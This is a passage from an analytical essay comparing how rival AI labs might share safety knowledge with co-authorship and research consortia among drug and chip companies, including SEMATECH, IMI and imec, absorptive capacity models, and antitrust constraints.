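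A lab could hide a borrowed test by renaming it or rewriting the questions. It could also appear to have learned more than it has, because a model whose training data contain the questions from a rival's safety test may score well even if the lab has learned nothing about safety. According to Wan and colleagues, no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlap with the tests it reports.

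### Hiring

Researchers' moves between labs are the hardest of these traces to hide, because researchers usually announce a new job or update a public profile. The moves show which way knowledge could have moved, but not how much of it the new employer used. A lab can make that harder to guess by giving recruits vague job titles or assigning them to work they haven't done before.

Restrictions on publishing can increase this flow. Carlini left Google DeepMind for a direct competitor largely because of such restrictions. Cunningham went from OpenAI to METR, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. Yann LeCun considered leaving Meta around the time of the dispute over FAIR's papers and was soon planning his own company, although he also disagreed with Meta about the direction of its research. When researchers leave for reasons like these,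 their old lab may lose more knowledge than the blocked papers would have revealed.

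## Joint publication by rival drug and chip firms

Drug companies have published research for decades while competing with each other for customers, and so have chip-makers. Their record gives some idea of how often rivals write papers together and how much they learn from each other without doing so. It offers only a rough comparison for AI labs, because most of the evidence on drug companies' joint papers is about papers written with universities.

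### Drug companies and university science

Cockburn and Henderson (1998), in *Absorptive Capacity, Coauthoring Behavior, and the Organization of Research in Drug Discovery*, studied how drug companies use publicly funded research. They measured a firm's "connectedness" to the scientific community by how often its scientists wrote papers with publicly funded researchers. An earlier version of the study, *Public-Private Interaction and the Productivity of Pharmaceutical Research* (1997), compared connectedness with the number of important patents each firm produced per research dollar.

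Better-connected firms tended to get more from their research. Cockburn and Henderson looked back on the work in *Publicly Funded Science and the Productivity of the Pharmaceutical Industry* (2001) and wrote that differences in how well firms drew on outside science corresponded to differences of as much as 30 percent in research productivity. The co-authorship data covered ten large firms.

But Cockburn and Henderson hesitated to put much weight on this result. The connected firms also employed more star scientists and were more likely to promote researchers for their standing among outside scientists. They may also have had better staff or management in ways the data didn't record. Any of these could raise productivity even if a firm learned nothing from its joint papers. Cockburn and Henderson concluded only that their results were consistent with the idea that using public science requires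 a set of costly activities, including writing papers with academics.

Economists call the ability to use outside knowledge absorptive capacity. The idea comes from Cohen and Levinthal, who argued in *Innovation and Learning* (1989) that a firm does research partly so that it can understand other people's. In their model, the knowledge available to firm $i$ is

$$z_i = M_i + \gamma_i\left(\theta \sum_{j \neq i} M_j + T\right),$$

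where $M_i$ is the firm's own research, $\theta$ the fraction of its rivals' research that leaks out, and $T$ knowledge from universities and government. The firm can use only a fraction $\gamma_i$ of what is available outside, and that fraction rises with its own research. The weight $w_{ij}$ in the pool model therefore combines two things, how much a rival lets out and how much the firm can take in.

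Suppose Alder's rivals have 150 units of research, a fifth of which leaks, and universities add another 20. Alder then has access to 50 units of outside knowledge. If its researchers can use 60 percent of this, it gains 30 units. If Alder closes its research group and the share it can use falls to 20 percent, it gains only 10, although its rivals and the universities have changed nothing.

This gives an AI lab a selfish reason to let its staff publish. A lab that stops them may become worse at using what others publish, because its researchers lose contact with outsiders. Two labs can also get very different amounts out of the same joint paper, since a lab with a strong safety team may learn a lot from a conversation that a lab with one safety researcher can do little with.

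Cockburn and Henderson also examined the histories of 21 important drugs introduced between 1965 and 1992, and found only five that companies had developed with essentially no help from public research. Knowledge often went in both directions. For example, a publicly funded researcher first made AZT in the early 1960s while looking for a cancer drug. The drug company Burroughs Wellcome kept it in a library of compounds for years, then sent it with about a dozen others to the US National Institutes of Health, where scientists had built a test for activity against HIV. Burroughs Wellcome ran the clinical trials and owned the patents, and the courts rejected claims that the patents should also have named government scientists as inventors. A list of inventors, like a byline, can leave out people who influenced the work.

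This evidence doesn't measure the value of a joint paper between two competitors. A drug company has less to fear from sharing information with a university than with a rival, because a university gains from publication and doesn't sell drugs. The 30 percent figure would therefore be a poor guide to what OpenAI gains by writing papers with Google DeepMind.

### Papers by two rival drug companies

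*Big Pharma, little science* (Rafols, Hopkins and colleagues, 2012) has data that allow a rough estimate of how often drug companies write papers with each other. It covers 160,841 papers published from 1995 to 2009 by staff of 15 large European and US drug companies. The share with an outside partner rose from 62.1 percent in 1998 to 71.7 percent in 2009. Most of these partners seem to have been public research organisations, which made up the vast majority of the companies' partners across the Atlantic.

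Rafols and colleagues did not report how many papers had authors from two of the 15 companies. But they used full counting, so a paper by Pfizer and Merck counts toward both companies' totals. Subtracting the number of distinct papers from the sum of the company totals gives the amount of double counting.

| | Sum of company totals | Separate papers | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight European companies | 86,287 | 84,863 | 1,424 |
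| Seven US companies | 79,669 | 78,194 | 1,475 |
| All 15 | 165,956 | 160,841 | 5,115 |

The surplus for all 15 companies exceeds the other two combined by 2,216 because it also includes papers written jointly by European and US companies. At most 5,115 papers, or 3.2 percent of the total, therefore had authors from more than one of these companies. The true number is a little lower because a paper by three companies adds two to the surplus. If about two-thirds of all the papers had an outside partner, roughly one in 20 of those included a rival from this group.

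The estimate could easily be off by a percentage point. For the European companies, the subtraction gives 1.7 percent, while Rafols and colleagues put the double counting at 2.5 percent. They also assigned papers to the companies that existed at the end of the period. Glaxo Wellcome and SmithKline Beecham merged in 2000, so a paper they wrote together as competitors in 1998 would count as the work of one company, which lowers the estimate. Papers by people who changed employer and listed both companies raise it. Large clinical trials in which two companies each supplied a drug but exchanged little research may also raise it.

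Rival drug companies publish together much less often than they publish with universities, but they have still learned from each other. Henderson and Cockburn, in *Scale, Scope and Spillovers*, found that spillovers between drug companies may play a major role in their research productivity. In 2001 they repeated that competitors' research had directly and significantly affected a company's own results. Companies read each other's patents and papers, and use a rival's success or failure with one kind of compound to decide where to look next. If spillovers were large in an industry where about 3 percent of papers had authors from two big competitors, a low rate of joint publication among AI labs would be weak evidence that little knowledge passes between them.

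### Fewer papers and more partners

The drug companies' publishing also declined. Rafols and colleagues found that the companies' output fell by 9 percent over the 15 years, while the number of papers in their main fields grew by 16 percent and the industry's research spending rose steeply. A later analysis, CWTS's *The landscape of scientific publication activity by Big Pharma*, followed 23 companies to 2016. These companies published more than 12,500 papers in 1995 and around 11,500 a year from 2001. Health research worldwide grew by 125 percent over the whole period.

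Drug companies' partners increasingly led the joint work. The share of collaborative papers with a first author from one of the 15 companies fell from 43 percent in 1998 to 35 percent in 2009. The share fell more in fields the companies were entering than in their traditional ones, which suggests they went to outsiders for skills they lacked.

The share of the drug companies' papers with more than one organisation rose slightly less than the share in a comparison sample from the same journals, which rose from 55.0 to 66.4 percent. An analyst who saw joint AI safety papers becoming more common would need the same kind of comparison, because author lists are growing in most of science.

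Rafols and colleagues could not be sure whether the companies were doing less research or publishing less of it. They thought in-house research had shrunk, since companies were closing laboratories as part of a wider corporate retreat from science. But they also suggested that companies were sharing results privately with chosen partners instead of publishing them. Such a company may share more knowledge than before but leave less public record of it. The same could be true of an AI lab that publishes less but gives outside evaluators more access to its models.

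By contrast, CWTS found that the number of clinical trial papers from the 23 companies doubled between 1995 and 2015. By the time a drug reaches human trials, the company usually has a patent on it, so rivals can't simply copy what they read. Regulators and the doctors who will prescribe the drug also want the evidence. System cards in AI are similar, since they contain test results for a model that is about to go on sale, while the methods used to train it stay private.

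Trial papers are also flawed evidence because companies have used ghost writers and published under the names of academics, who look more independent. The byline can therefore omit company researchers who largely wrote the paper, the reverse of honorary authorship.

### The Innovative Medicines Initiative

In 2008 the EU and the European drug industry launched the Innovative Medicines Initiative (IMI) to fund research on problems common to many drug companies. Public money went to universities and small firms, while the large companies mostly contributed staff time, data and materials. Much of the research was precompetitive, meaning that rivals share the results because none expects an advantage from owning them.

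IMI regularly commissioned reviews of the papers it funded, and its successor, the Innovative Health Initiative, has continued them. The 16th is *Bibliometric Analysis of Ongoing Projects* (2025). One review found that IMI papers were cited at twice the world average and that two-thirds of those from 2010 to 2020 appeared in high-impact journals, according to Research Professional News' *Quarter of publications from IMI projects in top 10 per cent*. An earlier review found that just over half of the papers had authors in more than one country, and that papers from more than one sector were cited more than the rest, according to Science|Business' *Innovative Medicines Initiative says its research matches the best*.

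"More than one sector" usually means a company and a university, so these figures don't show how often two drug companies wrote together. The Innovative Health Initiative's *Bibliometric Analysis of IHI and IMI Projects* (2024) reports that IHI's first four articles were all cross-sector, cross-institution and cross-country. A paper would meet all three descriptions whether one company or ten competing companies wrote it with a foreign university. Michel Goldman, who used to run IMI, thinks such measures don't properly reflect participants' interests, according to Science|Business.

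Two IMI projects show what rivals can exchange under careful arrangements. In eTOX, 13 drug companies pooled the results of old, mostly unpublished animal safety studies. Lhasa Limited, a non-profit, held the confidential data, so companies didn't have to show competitors the structures of secret compounds. In MELLODDY, a later project, ten companies trained shared machine-learning models to predict how compounds behave. Each company kept control of its own data, and the companies exchanged only encrypted updates to the models.

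The eTOX data are a close parallel to AI safety tests. A record that a compound damaged the liver helps every company avoid similar compounds, and the owner loses little by sharing it once it has abandoned the drug. AI labs have similar records of models they never released and training methods that made a model behave badly. They could give these to a neutral organisation without revealing how their current products work. Co-authorship would be a poor measure of such a project's value, since most of the benefit would come from the database.

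Partners in a consortium may not benefit equally. *More private than public* (2020), a critical report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, examined concerns that public bodies, non-profits and smaller companies might not have equal access to the data from IMI projects. If they didn't, two organisations could co-author a paper although only one could use the data behind it.

### What chip-makers shared at SEMATECH

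The best-known research consortium of competing companies is SEMATECH, which 14 US chip-makers, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, formed in 1987 when Japanese companies were overtaking them. The members together contributed around $100 million a year, and the US government contributed about the same. Each member paid 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million (Irwin and Klenow, *Sematech: Purpose and Performance*, 1996). SEMATECH had its own facility in Austin, Texas, and about 220 of its 400 technical staff were on loan from the members for six to 30 months.

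The members of SEMATECH, which didn't design or sell chips, first planned to develop manufacturing processes together. But a company's process was one of its main advantages over the others, so they were reluctant to reveal it. As Grindley, Mowery and Silverman recount in *SEMATECH and Collaborative Research* (1994), the consortium turned instead to the companies that supply chip-making machines, testing and improving their equipment and working on common standards. All the members needed better machines, and they could work on this together without explaining how they used their own.

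Part of the members' gain was therefore probably a rent spillover from their suppliers rather than a knowledge spillover from each other. The engineers on loan could still learn from each other during two years in the same building, but this would be much harder to measure.

In *High-Tech R&D Subsidies* (1996), Irwin and Klenow estimated how SEMATECH affected its members' research spending. Total spending should have risen if SEMATECH mainly committed members to research they would otherwise have left to others, and fallen if it mainly let them share results and stop duplicating each other's work. They compared members with other US chip companies and found that SEMATECH had led its members to cut research spending by about $300 million a year, which supports the sharing hypothesis.

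The members' cut in research spending was larger than SEMATECH's budget of about $200 million, so total research spending apparently fell by at least $100 million a year. That could be good if the members were getting the same results for less money, but spending doesn't measure what anyone learned. The members also chose to join, and most were large, established companies whose budgets might have grown more slowly than those of younger firms even without SEMATECH.

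The same ambiguity would arise if AI labs pooled their safety tests and then spent less on testing. They might have stopped building duplicate tests, or each might be relying on the others to do the work. To tell these explanations apart, an outsider would need to know whether the labs together still tested for as many dangers as before.

### Conversations, research centres and alliances

Chip companies also learn from each other outside formal consortia. In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994), an earlier study of memory chips, Irwin and Klenow found that a company learned about three times as much from making one more chip itself as from a rival making one. Companies learned as much from rivals abroad as from those at home. Since a company has many rivals, the total it learns from them could be large.

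In *How Does Knowledge Flow?* (1996), Melissa Appleyard used surveys to compare how such knowledge travels in the chip and steel industries. She distinguished public sources, such as journals, conferences and patents, from private ones, such as phone calls and visits between people at different companies. Public sources were more important in chips than in steel, where private exchange was common. Eric von Hippel had found in *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1987) that engineers at small US steel mills routinely gave competitors technical help and expected help in return.

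One plausible reason for the difference is that chip technology changes faster, so a useful trick is worth more to a rival while it is new. If so, AI researchers should be more like chip engineers than steel engineers, and much of what their labs learn from each other should come from public documents. Joint papers would then add fairly little. But survey respondents may also under-report favours their employers would object to, and the engineers Almeida and Kogut followed took knowledge with them when they changed jobs.

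Chip companies sometimes publish together. Many of them send staff to imec, a research centre in Leuven, Belgium, that opened in 1984. Partners such as Intel and Samsung pay to join a research programme and share its general results, but a company can keep results specific to its own products. Papers from imec sometimes identify an author as a company's "assignee", which helps to show who worked on site. But two assignees from rival companies may appear on the same paper after each working mainly with imec's staff, as can happen with a position paper whose organiser deals with each lab separately. The total number of imec papers therefore wouldn't show how often rivals worked together, and there seems to be no published count of papers with authors from rival chip-makers.

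A 2017 conference paper shows how much the results of a joint experiment can vary between companies on the same byline. *Stacked Nanosheet Gate-All-Around Transistor to Enable Scaling Beyond FinFET* (Loubet et al.) described a transistor whose gate, which switches the current on and off, surrounds several thin sheets of silicon. Its authors came from IBM, Samsung and GlobalFoundries, which all belonged to a research alliance led by IBM. Samsung and GlobalFoundries compete to make chips for other companies.

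GlobalFoundries stopped developing the most advanced kinds of chip in 2018, so it had little use for the design. Samsung began producing chips with transistors of this general type in 2022, but it had been researching similar ones since the early 2000s, so its case is not clear evidence of a spillover. Both companies almost certainly learned about the design through the collaboration, but that knowledge did not lead to a better product at GlobalFoundries, and it is uncertain whether it did at Samsung.

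### Why joint work was possible, and whether AI labs could copy it

Drug companies could share some research because patents protected their products, and chip companies could because their processes were hard to copy from a finished chip. AI labs rely mostly on secrecy. They can protect a model fairly well from competitors by keeping it on their own servers and selling access to it. But their secrets are largely methods that a person can remember and explain, so they have more reason than drug or chip companies to worry about what their staff say in a shared office.

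A neutral host also helped. SEMATECH, imec and Lhasa Limited sold no chips or drugs, so companies could give them information that they wouldn't have given each other. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and the Frontier Model Forum could play this role in AI. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. This sharing may carry more knowledge between labs than any joint paper, though outsiders see little of it. None of the three AI organisations has a facility like SEMATECH's, where staff from rival companies worked side by side for a year or two. A comparable centre for AI safety would need its own computing power and access to several labs' models.

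Chip companies had a strong financial reason to cooperate, because no single company wanted to pay for testing every new machine and each generation of chips cost more to research than the last. AI labs have less need to share the cost of safety research, because tests are cheap compared with training a frontier model. Computing power and experienced researchers are scarce, and the labs also want them for their products. A smaller company might gain more from sharing the cost, but it has less to offer the others.

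US antitrust law also discouraged competitors from doing research together, because companies that conspire against competition can be made to pay three times the damage they cause. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 reduced this risk. It required courts to weigh the benefits of a joint research venture against any harm to competition, and limited damages to the actual loss if the venture had notified the government. SEMATECH was formed three years later. The Act leaves some conduct unprotected, such as exchanging information about prices, costs or sales that the research does not reasonably require.

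The notices are useful to researchers because the government publishes the participants' names and a description of the work. If AI labs registered joint safety projects this way, outsiders would have a dated list of collaborations, including those that never led to a paper.

Sharing a method of testing for dangerous capabilities looks much like the research that the 1984 Act was meant to encourage. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law, because the information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. A warning about a flaw that affects several labs' models seems similar.

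An agreement to delay a model is riskier, because competitors would be agreeing to limit what they sell. Alaga and Schuett discussed this problem in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), which proposes that when one lab's model fails a dangerous capability evaluation, other labs should also pause certain research until it is safe to resume. The labs could do this voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract, use the same auditor, or follow a legal requirement. The first three could raise antitrust problems, most of which a legal requirement would remove.

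The legal position has also become less certain. In December 2024 the US antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which companies had used since 2000 to judge what was allowed. A cautious lawyer would probably tell a lab's staff to exchange as little as possible in private. Signing a public position paper is much safer, since anyone can read what the competitors have agreed to. Antitrust worries may partly explain why the recent prominent joint papers are mostly position papers. A lab that doesn't want to share can also use these worries as an excuse, and an outsider can't easily tell whether the legal obstacle is real.

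### What a fair comparison needs

It would be tempting to put the drug companies' 3 percent next to a similar figure for AI labs. But the number of joint papers depends heavily on how much each company publishes. A common correction divides the joint papers of two companies by the geometric mean of their totals:

$$s_{AB} = \frac{n_{AB}}{\sqrt{n_A\,n_B}}.$$

Suppose two drug companies publish 1,000 papers each, ten of them together, and two AI labs publish 40 safety papers each, two of them together. The drug companies have five times as many joint papers, but these make up only 1% of each company's papers, a score of 0.01. The labs' joint papers make up 5% of each lab's safety papers, a score of 0.05.

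With so few papers, chance can also affect the counts. Strauss and colleagues counted 383 company papers on AI safety and reliability. If 3 percent had authors from two rival companies, that would be 11 or 12 papers. At the same rate, Delaney and colleagues' set of 80 would be expected to contain two or three, with about a 9 percent chance of containing none. Finding no joint papers among those 80 would therefore not show that AI labs cooperate less than drug companies.

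The drug figure covers everything the companies published, from chemistry to clinical trials, while the AI figure would cover only safety papers. Papers on drug toxicity would be a closer match, since rivals have more reason to share their findings in that area.

| What the comparison needs | Drug companies | Chip companies | AI labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same unit: papers with staff of two or more rivals | Only an estimate, from Rafols and colleagues' company totals | No count. Someone would have to sort imec's and the alliances' papers by employer. | A few prominent papers, but no full count |
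| Field size: all the papers by the same companies | 160,841 from 1995 to 2009 | No matching total | 80 or 383 safety papers, depending on the study |
| Firm-to-firm share | About 3 percent at most | Unknown | Unknown |
| Same kind of paper | All research together, with no separate figure for safety | Individual experiments, with no overall breakdown | Position papers and experiments together |

Only the drug column has a figure for the firm-to-firm share, and the data for it end in 2009. Researchers could extend it to 2016 with the data behind CWTS's analysis if they identified papers by companies that were still competitors at the time. For AI labs, they would first need a complete list of safety papers with each author's employer, including the preprints and blog posts that the usual databases leave out.
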